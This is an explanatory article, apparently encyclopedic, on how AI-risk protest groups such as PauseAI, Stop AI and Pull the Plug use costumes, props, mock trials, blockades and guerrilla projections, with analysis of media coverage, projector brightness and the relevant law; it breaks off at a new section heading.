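# Costumes, props, performances and projections in protests about AI risk

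## What a visual stunt is and who stages them over AI

Protests about AI risk are demonstrations against the companies that build increasingly powerful artificial intelligence and the governments that let them. Organised groups took up the cause in 2023, within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, and their crowds have been tiny for most of the time since. Two people turned up to the first protest by the British branch of PauseAI, outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). By November 2026 PauseAI could bring out around 1,000, its largest rally to date according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). That is still a small crowd for a cause that wants to halt an industry, and small crowds make dull photographs, so some groups have brought costumes, robots and giant heads. On 5 December 2026,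 outsize satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a few hundred marchers from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street.

Those heads are a visual stunt, a protest action meant mainly to produce a picture that carries its message. One way to tell a stunt from other protests is to imagine it without cameras. A giant papier-mâché head would then achieve very little. A plain picket would lose some of its reach, but the people with placards would still be talking to employees at the door and handing leaflets to passers-by. A blockade would lose even less, because it is meant to stop work. Before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in October 2024, the protest group Stop AI claimed in a press release that a small group could easily halt the most advanced AI development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of its organisers claimed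 less, saying that a small group could be a nuisance to the company and draw public attention, but that stopping AI development would take many communities acting together. A hunger strike works through endurance and the hardship of the person fasting. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, whereas someone who comes back every day does.

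Real actions mix these types. In November 2025 an investigator climbed on stage during a public event in San Francisco and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena for the trial of activists who had blocked the company's door. The subpoena had a legal use, and serving it on stage made it national news.

The idea that a picture can be the action, and not just a record of it, owes most to Kevin DeLuca, an American scholar of rhetoric. In *Image Politics* (1999), he studied "image events", his term for acts that environmental groups such as Greenpeace and Earth First! staged for television. In his best-known case, from 1975, Greenpeace activists in small inflatable boats put themselves between a Soviet whaling ship and a whale. The whalers fired over their heads and killed the whale, but film of the confrontation reached a mass audience and changed how many people pictured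 whaling. DeLuca argued that such scenes were themselves politics, and that critics were wrong to dismiss them as publicity for more serious politics elsewhere. His argument is about what stunts are and leaves open how often they work.

### What the protesters fear and what they ask for

The protesters' central fear is losing control of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others are trying to build AI that surpasses human abilities, and the protesters believe that nobody yet knows how to make such a system do what people want, and that it might therefore cause human extinction. The heads of those three companies signed a statement in 2023 ranking the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Each company can respond to demands that it stop by saying that its rivals would carry on. A conditional pause is meant to address this objection by having an AI company commit to stop developing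 more powerful models if its main competitors verifiably do the same. Stop The AI Race (2026), the campaign that has made the idea a slogan, adds that independent auditors would check compliance. A company that signs up would not have to stop until the others did. By the campaign's account, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2026 that he was open to the idea but that international coordination stood in the way. Anthropic's research institute has since written that the company expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so, in a passage that the novelist Robin Sloan quotes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Trazzi, in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, objects that expecting to do something is not a commitment to do it.

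### The groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful AI models worldwide until it can proceed safely and under democratic control. Its protesters sign a code of conduct that commits them to remain nonviolent and obey the law.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024 after PauseAI, where both had been involved, rejected their calls for civil disobedience (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as smarter-than-human AI. Its members have blocked entrances and chained doors shut. The group calls itself non-violent, and both it and PauseAI have condemned the threats and violence linked to individuals on the movement's fringe.

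Stop the AI Race is Trazzi's campaign for the conditional pause. It traces its demand to September 2025, the month of his fast. On 21 March 2026, it marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi had written two days earlier that Anthropic prompted the march by removing a commitment to pause from its safety policy. The campaign keeps within the law. In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, Mehta (2026) reassured hesitant readers that police would escort the next march, in July, from start to finish.

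QuitGPT, which took off online in early February 2026, is a consumer boycott, so people can take part without breaking the law. It urges people to cancel ChatGPT until OpenAI's executives stop donating to Donald Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and until the company rules out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. Its organisers claimed 1.5 million participants by early March, but Farrant (2026) noted in *Cancel ChatGPT* that this figure includes people who only shared a boycott message.

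Pull the Plug started in Britain in late 2025. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The group wants citizens' assemblies, made up of ordinary people advised by experts, to make legally binding decisions about AI. Its *About Us* page describes it as non-violent and "not anti-AI". Non-violence is a looser commitment than PauseAI's pledge to obey the law.

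Extinction Rebellion, the oldest of the six, began in Britain in 2018 as a climate movement and later took up AI. Its trainers teach new activists that disruptive lawbreaking sets it apart from other green groups. It applies its three standing demands to AI: tell the truth about the risks, act now on safeguards, and let citizens decide together what the limits should be. Its march with Pull the Plug in December 2026 was milder than its reputation would suggest, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

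PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are mainly concerned about human extinction, although Stop AI has lately given more attention to jobs, surveillance and weapons. PauseAI and Stop AI fear the same outcome but disagree about breaking the law, for example by chaining a door, so the severity of the harm a group fears does not determine whether it will break the law. The other three groups care mostly about harms already under way. QuitGPT focuses on political money and military use, while Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion focus on data centres, livelihoods and the concentration of power in a few American companies.

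Several of the most theatrical actions come from people in this second camp. The giant heads appeared in a march about corporate control and data centres. QuitGPT's organisers, interviewed in *Raving Against the Machine*, said they were "not taking ourselves too seriously" and welcomed a QuitGPT rave at the University of California, Berkeley. In New York, marchers in gnome hats carried a giant cardboard smartphone labelled "ChatGPT". 404 Media described the protest as an experiment in having fun without technology platforms. So a striking picture of an AI protest may have nothing to do with extinction, and press interest in a giant Zuckerberg head is weak evidence of how editors would treat a warning about extinction.

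Joint marches make it even harder to separate protests about AI risk from protests about other AI concerns. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. A reporter from Transformer found marchers worried about illustration work, water use and children as well as superintelligence. Crowd estimates varied. PauseAI announced more than 300, Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, and a volunteer who wrote up the march for Extinction Rebellion UK remembered thousands.

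### From the street to a changed mind

Any stunt has to go through several steps before it can change an opinion or a decision. Activists stage it, someone photographs it, an editor chooses the picture over everything else available that day, a reporter decides what the story is, and a reader sees the result.

A stunt can succeed at one link and fail at the next, because a different person with different aims decides at each. Activists control only the first two links, and they cannot control what a reporter writes under a photograph. To help with those two, PauseAI's guide advises organisers to find a photographer who is not taking part, stand close together, put a company logo or a government building behind the group, and crop the photograph tightly so that the crowd looks bigger. PauseAI also offers small grants for large props and warns against swear words on signs, because news media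 often will not print them.

Editors choose odd pictures because they are odd, but the oddness may then become the story and can work against the protesters. In September 2026 the conservative blog Legal Insurrection covered a round of AI protests under the headline *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, presenting the robots as evidence that the alarm was fake. A partisan blog was unlikely to be kind anyway, but its coverage shows that a stunt can attract attention without getting a favourable hearing.

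Press coverage does not always get a response from the company being protested. Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic and Trazzi's shorter one in London were covered by Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge, but neither company responded, according to Morgan (2026) in *Inside the AI resistance*. The organisers of Stop the AI Race, however, concluded from later events that public pressure works. They had asked Hassabis in September 2025 to commit to a conditional pause, and some months later he said he was open to one. Pressure may have influenced him, but their only evidence is the order of events, and he may have had other reasons. Mehta's *You should come to the AI protest*, which argues for marching, includes in its reading list a volume edited by the sociologist Marco Giugni, recommended for its account of how hard it is to prove that movements caused the outcomes people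 credit to them.

Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI in September 2026, its biggest recorded surge. Foot attributes the surge to news of AI agents hacking companies and to talk of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Miller, the British branch's director, credited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and gone public with his fears. Anyone who had staged a stunt at the time could have wrongly credited it with bringing in the new members.

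Activists can also bypass reporters and editors by posting the picture themselves, though they still have to persuade the viewer. QuitGPT's organisers say their first Instagram post drew 20 million views.

### Action logic, and two kinds of support

Much of a stunt's later effect depends on whether a stranger can understand the picture. Activist trainers use the term "action logic" for how well an outsider can tell from the action itself what the protesters oppose and what they demand. A sit-in across OpenAI's gate has plenty of it, because the protesters are blocking people from going in to build the thing they want stopped. The gnome hats have very little. An organiser had to explain to 404 Media's reporter that they referred to a Dutch anarchist group of the 1970s, and a bystander who missed the explanation saw only people in pointed hats. Climate activists had the same problem when they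 threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, since nothing in the painting suggests oil.

The conditional pause is hard to convey in a visual stunt. Sloan joined the July march in San Francisco because he admired the demand, which struck him as a real objective that someone could meet. He also enjoyed the robot and the marching band. But a robot in a parade can show at most that the parade is about machines. It cannot show the proposal's central condition, that each company would stop only if the others did. Banners and speeches have to explain that, and a cropped photograph may leave out both.

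A reader who understands the picture forms two judgements, which can differ. Support for the protesters is approval of the people and their methods, while support for the cause is agreement with the change they want. Someone can find a man in a giant Musk head ridiculous and still want AI companies regulated, or enjoy the brass band and go home with no view on frontier models. A survey that measures only one kind of support will miss this difference.

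Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself declared that its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and says that more moderate groups then won policy changes. The case shows that an unpopular group can make its issue better known, though it does not prove that support for the cause rose.

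PauseAI's advice addresses judgements of both the cause and the protesters. In its guide, PauseAI tells organisers that there is no evidence of a "backfire" effect from peaceful protest. It also warns them that some people already think they are crazy and that they must take care not to confirm it. The two statements are compatible, but only the second gives a group reason to hesitate over a costume.

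## Costumes, props and staged scenes at AI protests

The danger that PauseAI and Stop AI warn about is hard to photograph. Greenpeace could film a whale and a harpoon, and campaigners against nuclear weapons had pictures of Hiroshima. Human extinction caused by AI is in the future, if it happens at all, and the work that might cause it takes place in data centres and ordinary offices. In early 2026 a small crowd outside OpenAI's headquarters chanted that they did not want a robot war, while people who were probably employees walked in and out and avoided their eyes. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* notes the contrast between the apocalyptic slogans and the mundane scene. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, captured a similar contrast at the July march in San Francisco, with banners, sunshine and blue balloons outside OpenAI's glass-walled offices. In some of those pictures,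 only the lettering on the banners makes it clear that the event is a protest.

Activists get around the problem by borrowing images that people already know. These can depict the machine, the executives who build it, the people it might harm, or a judgement on the company. The choices differ in action logic, and costumes and props mostly supply only half of it, by showing what the protesters oppose. Protesters usually have to state the other half, their demand, in words on a banner or in a speech, so part of what makes a prop good is that it leaves room for those words.

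### The machine

A robot is the obvious choice for a costume or prop at an AI protest, because audiences have learned from decades of films what a dangerous machine looks like. Activists draw on those films in what they say, too. Outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025, Sam Kirchner of Stop AI told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that the company was "literally building Skynet in there", referring to the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

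The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty against weapons that can choose and attack targets without human control. At its launch in London in April 2013, long before ChatGPT, a robot handed out the campaign's leaflets in Parliament Square, and the press photographed it. The campaign later adopted a friendly robot mascot called David Wreckham, a pun on the footballer David Beckham, and took it to the United Nations in New York in 2019.

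The robot suited that campaign better than it suits PauseAI. An autonomous weapon is a machine with a body, so the prop resembled what the campaign opposed, and the campaign's name stated the demand. The systems PauseAI fears most are programs running in data centres. A walking robot tells passers-by that the danger comes from machines, but wrongly suggests that those machines will be walking robots. It also reminds people of science fiction films, which is awkward for protesters trying to persuade them that the danger is real.

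On 7 September 2026, around 30 real robots, some humanoid and some shaped like dogs, waved flags and walked in circles outside Poland's digital affairs ministry in Warsaw while loudspeakers played chants such as "Defend workplaces" and "Don't wait, regulate". According to the AFP report *Robots take to Warsaw streets to protest rampant AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Democratism, an initiative that wants a public debate about how AI and robots will affect the labour market, organised the protest. The initiative's organiser, Grzegorz Kulis, wanted rules to protect workers from being replaced by humanoid robots and by AI that does office work. He said the robots were there to attract passers-by and to show what such machines can already do.

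The working humanoids are evidence as well as props, because viewers can judge what a real machine can do instead of having to imagine it, as they would with a person in a cardboard robot suit. For a protest about jobs, the action logic is fairly high because the machine that might take the job is standing there, although the robots on show could do little to illustrate the loss of office work. A viewer with the sound off could also mistake the scene for a product demonstration. That would be understandable, since Kulis is the chief information officer of a robotics company and also runs an employment agency.

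Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, came out to talk to Kulis and agreed that uncontrolled AI models in humanoid robots were a major problem. Ministers rarely come out to meet protesters, but Gawkowski had little to lose because he already favoured regulation, which the robot protest was calling for. His ministry had drafted the law, signed in July, that put the European Union's AI Act into practice in Poland.

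### A robot, a brass band and a dinosaur

The robot at the San Francisco march on 11 July 2026 was used to promote a conditional pause, a harder message to convey. The organisers' invitation, *Stop The AI Race March*, put the question of such a pause to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It gave an earlier date in June, promised a peaceful event and told people to bring their families and dogs.

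Sloan photographed what he called a "rabble-rousing robot" and found the mood "goofy and polite". A brass band played, and someone came as Barney, the purple dinosaur from American children's television. Sloan wrote in a caption that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, was "here in spirit". Hunter photographed a large banner reading "STOP THE AI RACE", an orange one for PauseAI, and a blue one reading "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE".

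The Barney costume has almost no action logic, because most people who recognise the character will think of songs about sharing rather than extinction. It can still be useful, because a silly costume makes a crowd less frightening. In what activists call tactical frivolity, protesters deliberately use silliness, often animal costumes, to make themselves look harmless and their opponents look heavy-handed. Opponents only look heavy-handed if they overreact, which was unlikely at a march with a planned police escort.

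The band also had a small drawback. Sloan loved it but wondered in brackets who had paid for it, a question that becomes more natural the better the show is. A sympathetic marcher can ask it idly, but someone who already suspects that money is behind the alarm about AI will ask it with more conviction.

The organisers' case for the demand was too detailed to convey through costumes. In their invitation, they pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said at Davos in January that he would "figure something out" if he and Demis Hassabis were the only ones in the race. They added that OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to building artificial general intelligence. They cited these statements to show that each company had already come close to agreeing to the demand.

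The route came closest to depicting the demand. The marchers started at OpenAI, crossed the Fourth Street bridge to Anthropic and, by Hunter's account, went on to Google DeepMind. Taking the same question from one rival to the next fairly represented a proposal under which each would stop if the others did, but the offices are too far apart to fit into one photograph.

### The executives

Showing a real person's face avoids some of the problems of using a robot, because viewers can see who the protesters think is responsible. Oversized heads are well established in political protest. For years, Oxfam has posed campaigners in giant caricature heads of world leaders near summits. The heads are practical for small groups because two or three performers can fill a picture that would otherwise need a crowd.

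Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led the "March Against The Machines" on 5 December 2026 with giant prop heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Extinction Rebellion likes large props. In September, its supporters followed a giant casserole through London, banging pots and pans, to demand that the government publish a full national security assessment of climate dangers (Extinction Rebellion UK, *Extinction Rebellion protesters take to the streets*, 2026). A stranger would need someone to explain the casserole, but could make a good guess at the meaning of a huge Zuckerberg head.

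The guess would be close to the organisers' complaint. Pull The Plug writes of a few American technology companies "overshadowing every aspect of our lives", and a head several times the normal size illustrates that almost literally. The route also helped, since giant-headed figures of two American billionaires heading for Downing Street are a reasonable image of corporate power over a British government.

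The parade did not depict the changes protesters wanted. Mills reports demands for immediate state controls on the expansion of AI and the growth of data centres. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asked for regulation and more democratic oversight, and listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among its reasons. After the march, a people's assembly met to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. This was closer to what Pull The Plug wants than anything in the parade, but a discussion is hard to convey in a striking photograph.

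Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertised a placard-making evening three days before the march, with food and materials supplied. Making placards gives people who cannot build a giant head a way to take part, and it lets the crowd behind the heads carry explanations. It also gives the organisers less control over the message. One slogan on the march was "Stop AI before it stops us", which fits poorly with the group's description of itself as not anti-AI.

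Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, reported the next day on the march for Telugu-speaking readers and mentioned the giant figures with the two men's faces. Kumar begins with people's fears of losing their jobs and of machines gaining more influence over their lives. In their call, the organisers had mentioned jobs only to say that the promised ones had not appeared. The figures show whom the protesters blame, but viewers and reporters can attach whichever grievance they find most natural.

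Fame also distorts the choice of target. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced AI, but caricatures of them work because they are famous for other things as well. Hassabis leads one of the companies that PauseAI worries about most, but far fewer people would recognise him. One sign at the February 2026 march through King's Cross called him "Demis the Menace", according to AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest*. The pun works outside his office, where his staff will read it, but would probably confuse tourists.

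A prop head of a chief executive suits the complaint that a few men have too much power. It suits the demand for a conditional pause less well, because a company with a nicer chief executive would still have the same rivals.

### The victims

AI protesters seem to depict the victims less often, at least in costume. Other movements do it readily. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion activists lay down as if dead beneath the blue whale skeleton in London's Natural History Museum. A "die-in" like this shows that people will die but not why, and it could equally be used to protest war or unsafe roads. Holding one outside an AI company's door would partly explain the cause.

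People already harmed by AI can appear at protests as themselves. An illustrator who has lost work, for example, can carry a sign that says so. Extinction would kill everyone, so no one protester stands out as a victim of it. Protesters have mostly handled this with deadpan jokes. A sign in King's Cross read "EXTINCTION=BAD", and somebody in San Francisco held up a polite request not to be killed. Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026) describes a woman who wore a billboard over her head and looked out through the two Os of the word "TOOL". The image is striking, but a passer-by might not be able to tell whether the tool was the AI or the person.

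PauseAI has tended to talk about death rather than depict it with costumes or props. At its London protest in June 2025, Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, said AI would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids" (Loubser, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*). Tom Bibby, the group's communications officer, said at the same event that he did not want to frighten people, but then said they should be very frightened if nothing changed.

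### A mock trial outside Google DeepMind

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London offices, with a judge, a gavel and a jury. Because a court considers what somebody has already done, the protesters didn't have to depict the future. They did need an offence to accuse the company of, and Google had done something that could plausibly count as one.

In 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, Google promised to test its models rigorously, consider results from independent evaluators as appropriate, and be open about the process, including any part that governments played in it. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a report on its safety testing. The protesters who were about to stage the trial were not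 alone in saying that Google had broken its word. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, described the release as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the American government and at international summits.

Google published a short "model card" about a month after the release. According to PauseAI, the card covered some internal tests and did not mention external ones. A later version referred to external testers without naming them, and Google would not tell *Fortune* whether any government had been involved.

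A real defence lawyer could have raised two points. The words "as appropriate" leave Google a good deal of discretion over outside evaluators, and the duty to report may not have started yet, because Google had called the March release experimental. PauseAI anticipated the second point. Its first demand was that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it. It also asked Google for a timetable for future safety reports, and to specify which government agencies and outside organisations test each model, and when.

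These requests are modest for a group whose ultimate goal, according to the same page, is a moratorium on the most advanced AI. They suit a trial because a jury can decide whether a company published a document on time, but not whether AI will kill everyone. A verdict on that second question from a dozen protesters would not persuade anyone who didn't already agree.

The props were cheap and easy to recognise. Judges in England do not use gavels, but most people know courtrooms partly from American television and recognise a judge at once by the gavel. The jury gave several members of a small crowd a part to play. It also stood in for a real one. As PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* notes, the Seoul commitments were voluntary, so no real court was going to hear the case. Ella Hughes, who organised the protest, told Loubser that Google needed a reminder that people were paying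 attention "even if the politicians are letting things slide".

A passer-by could tell that the protesters were accusing the company in the building behind them of doing something wrong, but could not see that the offence was a late and incomplete safety report. A staged trial can explain this more naturally than a robot costume or a giant head can, because people expect someone in a courtroom scene to read out the charge.

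The message broadened once people were chanting and talking to reporters. One of the chants, "Stop the race, it's unsafe", is about competition between companies, not model cards. Loubser's report for the *Islington Tribune* opened with the warning that AI could wipe everybody out, and mentioned the Seoul promises only after Bergman's remarks. Hughes also talked about law graduates in Germany who were struggling to find work. The caption on the main photograph described the people in it simply as PauseAI protesters outside Google's offices. PauseAI had written a tight script, but its members understandably strayed from it, because most of them had come mainly for reasons other than a missing document.

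Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it was committed to developing AI safely and continued to evolve its testing and reporting, but it did not answer the specific charge. Two months later, 60 British lawmakers made much the same accusation in an open letter, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that PauseAI organised the letter too, and that its members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. These emails explain the signatures more directly than the trial does, though the trial may have helped by giving the members a clear grievance to write about.

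### A trial without cameras

A year later, the New York marchers in gnome hats held a mock trial of OpenAI and Sam Altman in Washington Square Park. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes witnesses accusing Altman from a soapbox of training AI on artists' work, causing delusions in users, and worsening the climate crisis with data centres. One young person had got into trouble for using AI to write an essay. The crowd shouted "GUILTY!" and, led by an executioner with a hammer, stamped on the cardboard phone they had carried there.

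This trial was broader than PauseAI's in almost every respect. Anyone could bring a charge, the phone was punished, and the trial ended without a demand for OpenAI to meet. As a message to outsiders, it was much weaker.

The organisers, however, staged the events mainly for the people in the park. They asked bystanders to stop filming and had journalists sign a long paper scroll promising not to turn the events into short videos. Their spokesperson was a puppet made of rubbish, which kept the organisers anonymous. Despite the costumes, the events would have worked just as well without cameras, because the organisers relied mostly on the fun of taking part to make their argument. Small AI groups that copy the gnome hats to get into the newspapers would be copying the least important part of the events.

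### A chained door and a real subpoena

Stop AI has used fewer costumes and taken greater legal risks. On 22 February 2025, Guido Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors. He and others sat in front of the doors until police removed some of them. Kirchner said through a megaphone that they were locking the doors to try to stop the company from building artificial general intelligence.

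The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, as KQED noted. The chain can't have stopped much work, so the blockade was much closer to a visual stunt than it first appears, though it still led to arrests. It made an unusually good image because it showed the remedy Stop AI wants from the government, a company shut down, rather than the machine or the victims. A locked chain costs less than a robot, and of all the props at these protests it comes closest to conveying both what the protesters oppose and what they want.

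The arrests led to the group's most famous scene. Kirchner, Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, faced trespassing and other charges over their protests at OpenAI, and their defence wanted Altman as a witness. In November 2025, a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at San Francisco's Sydney Goldstein Theater with Steve Kerr, the Golden State Warriors basketball coach.

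This scene needed no giant figure of Altman, because he was there in person. The public defender's office said its investigators had already tried to serve him with the subpoena at OpenAI's headquarters and online, so they had a practical reason to approach him in public. Serving him in a full theatre was also effective as a protest, because the audience saw somebody call a powerful man to account. They could not have known from the subpoena what he was being called to account for, or what Stop AI wanted. Reichstadter gave the scene a meaning afterwards by saying that Altman would have to testify that he was knowingly endangering humanity, though a subpoena cannot dictate a witness's answers.

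The defendants readily admitted blocking OpenAI's business and told KQED that they were fighting the charges to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said that their trial would be the first time in history that a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction from AI. But a jury in a trespass case decides only whether the defendants trespassed, and it would hear much about extinction only if the judge allowed the defendants to argue that they had acted out of necessity.

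The real case went less smoothly than PauseAI's jury performance. Altman's lawyers tried to have the subpoena thrown out, and at a hearing on 21 November a judge left that decision to the trial judge. Kirchner missed the hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. That day OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities believed had come from him, and he and Stop AI parted ways. By early December, when the trial was due to begin, Reichstadter was back in jail for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI, and the court had moved the start to the end of January.

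## Projections, chalk and messages on buildings

Writing on a wall or pavement can state a demand that a costume would need a banner to explain. Nobody has to be in the photograph, so a small group can avoid the embarrassment of showing how few people came. If the wall belongs to the company or government under criticism, the location also identifies the target.

### How a guerrilla projection works

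In a guerrilla projection, activists project words or film onto a building without the owner's permission, often from a van or a pavement across the street. The image lasts only until they switch off the projector or the police make them stop. Few people will walk past in that time, and most of the audience will see only a photograph or video, so the activists need a good photographer as much as a good projector.

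Brightness is the main technical problem. Manufacturers rate projectors in lumens, the total amount of light they put out. How well a message shows up depends on lux, the number of lumens landing on each square metre of wall. Suppose a 20,000-lumen projector, a large machine of the kind that lights concerts, fills an area 10 metres high and 20 metres wide:

20,000 lumens ÷ (10 m × 20 m) = 100 lux

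Many projectors produce a 16:10 picture, so an image 20 metres wide is 12.5 metres high. If the message takes up only 10 metres of that height, a fifth of the light falls outside it, leaving 80 lux on the message.

Light already on the wall also makes a projection harder to read. British street lamps typically give residential roads about 2 to 15 lux at ground level, and shop windows or floodlights can raise a city-centre façade to several tens of lux. On a wall that already receives 10 lux, the large projector's white letters get 110 lux before losses, 11 times as much as the wall around them. A 3,000-lumen office projector covering the same area adds only 15 lux, so its letters are two and a half times as bright as the wall. If the wall already receives 50 lux, the office projector's letters are only 30 per cent brighter than the wall, and the slogan is barely visible. A longer camera exposure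 does not help much, because it brightens the wall and the letters together.

A group with a small projector can keep its message bright by making it smaller. A 3,000-lumen projector can cover 30 square metres at 100 lux, enough for a short slogan that a photographer can crop tightly. Moving the projector back dims the image only if the image also grows, and a long lens can keep it the same size from much further away. With an ordinary lens, the projector might have to stand 30 metres from the wall to make an image 20 metres wide.

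Projections show up best on pale, matt stone. Glass works poorly because much of the light passes through it or bounces off as it would from a mirror. OpenAI's glass-walled offices would make a much worse screen than a parliament building, unless the blinds were down. A 20,000-lumen projector can draw around two kilowatts, so it needs a generator or a large battery, and it may take two people to lift. An office projector can run from a portable battery.

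### Few AI projections, and some precedents

There is no well-documented case of PauseAI, Stop AI or another AI risk group projecting a message onto a company's office, a parliament or a summit venue. The nearest recent action came from an environmental group and took place indoors. In October 2026, Greenpeace Germany activists projected "NVIDIA, clean up your dirty business" onto the stage in Berlin during a keynote speech by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA. They also unrolled a banner with the same words, according to Greenpeace International's *Greenpeace disrupts NVIDIA's CEO keynote speech at NVIDIA GTC Conference* (2026).

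The slogan "Dirty business" had an excellent site and a captive audience, but it could refer to almost anything. *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) led instead with protesters' questions about a specific accusation, that the company's chips were turning up in Russian weapons. Huang replied that these were "all important issues" but asked to get through his speech.

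Activists have projected messages onto a technology company's headquarters before. In November 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Alan Marling projected scrolling insults about Musk onto its San Francisco building, including "Space Karen" and "worthless billionaire". A video of the projection went viral and was later displayed at ACMI, a museum of screen culture in Melbourne. The insults were easy to understand and share, but they didn't include any demands.

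The best-known recent British case shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of projections. On 16 September 2025, as Donald Trump arrived for a state visit, the campaign group Led By Donkeys projected a nine-minute film onto Windsor Castle, where the king was about to host him. The film included pictures of Trump with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Showing it on the king's own walls made it about Britain's decision to honour Trump as well as about his past.

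Police arrested four men, and the arrests drew their own news coverage. DW's *Trump at Windsor* (2025) reported them under a Reuters photograph of the projection, and The New Arab's *Four arrested over Trump, Epstein Windsor Castle projection* (2025) used a Getty picture. Index on Censorship (2025) included the case in its weekly round-up of threats to free expression. Led By Donkeys called the arrests a "ridiculous overreaction", according to the radio station Mansfield 103.2, and LBC quoted the group as calling it "rather Orwellian" to arrest people over what it considered journalism. When the police dropped the case, the picture ran again, for example in The Independent's *Four held over Trump-Epstein projection on Windsor Castle face no further action*.

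So the police helped to publicise the film they had tried to stop. But the group already had a national reputation, the international press was in Windsor for the visit, and Trump's links to Epstein were already in the news. A little-known AI group projecting onto an office on an ordinary evening would have none of those advantages and would still risk arrest.

In September 2014, the Illuminator, a New York collective that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests, projected messages onto the Metropolitan Museum of Art to protest the museum's new plaza, named after its donor, the oil billionaire David Koch. Police arrested three members for unlawfully posting advertisements. New York's law on the offence applies to somebody who "posts, paints or otherwise affixes" material to another person's property, and a projection attaches nothing to the building. The charges did not lead to convictions,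 and the three sued the city.

### The law on projecting

No English statute deals specifically with guerrilla projection. Activists who set up a projector on private land without permission are trespassing, which is usually a matter for the civil courts. If they stand on a public pavement, the building's owner has a weaker claim, because trespass normally requires a physical intrusion. The owner could sue for nuisance instead, but would struggle to show that a few minutes of light had seriously interfered with the use of the building.

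Advertising rules may apply to a projection even if nobody is selling anything. English planning law counts an illuminated sign as an advertisement if it serves as an "announcement", so a council could plausibly treat a projected slogan as one. Displaying an advertisement without the necessary consent can bring a fine of up to £2,500.

Criminal charges are a bigger worry. The police arrested the four men at Windsor on suspicion of offences including malicious communications and public nuisance. The first covers sending someone a threatening or grossly offensive message to cause distress or anxiety, which doesn't fit a film projected onto a castle very well. Public nuisance is broader and, under a 2022 law, includes causing the public serious distress, annoyance or inconvenience without a reasonable excuse. Its maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The police dropped the case, so no court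 decided whether the projection met either definition.

In the United States, the First Amendment strongly protects political messages, especially from a public pavement. It does not give activists a right to use private land, and cities can still enforce their own neutral rules, which vary, on things like signs, noise and obstruction. The legal scholar Maureen Brady argued in *Property and Projection* (2020) that the traditional law of trespass and nuisance fits unwanted projections badly, because the light touches nothing and may do the owner no financial harm. That leaves the owner with few remedies, but police can still make an arrest and take the projector, as happened to the Illuminator.

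PauseAI has pledged to obey the law, so an unauthorised projection would be awkward for the group even where a conviction is unlikely. The group could project onto a nearby building with the owner's permission, but this would lose the effect of putting the accusation on the target's own wall.

### Chalk outside OpenAI

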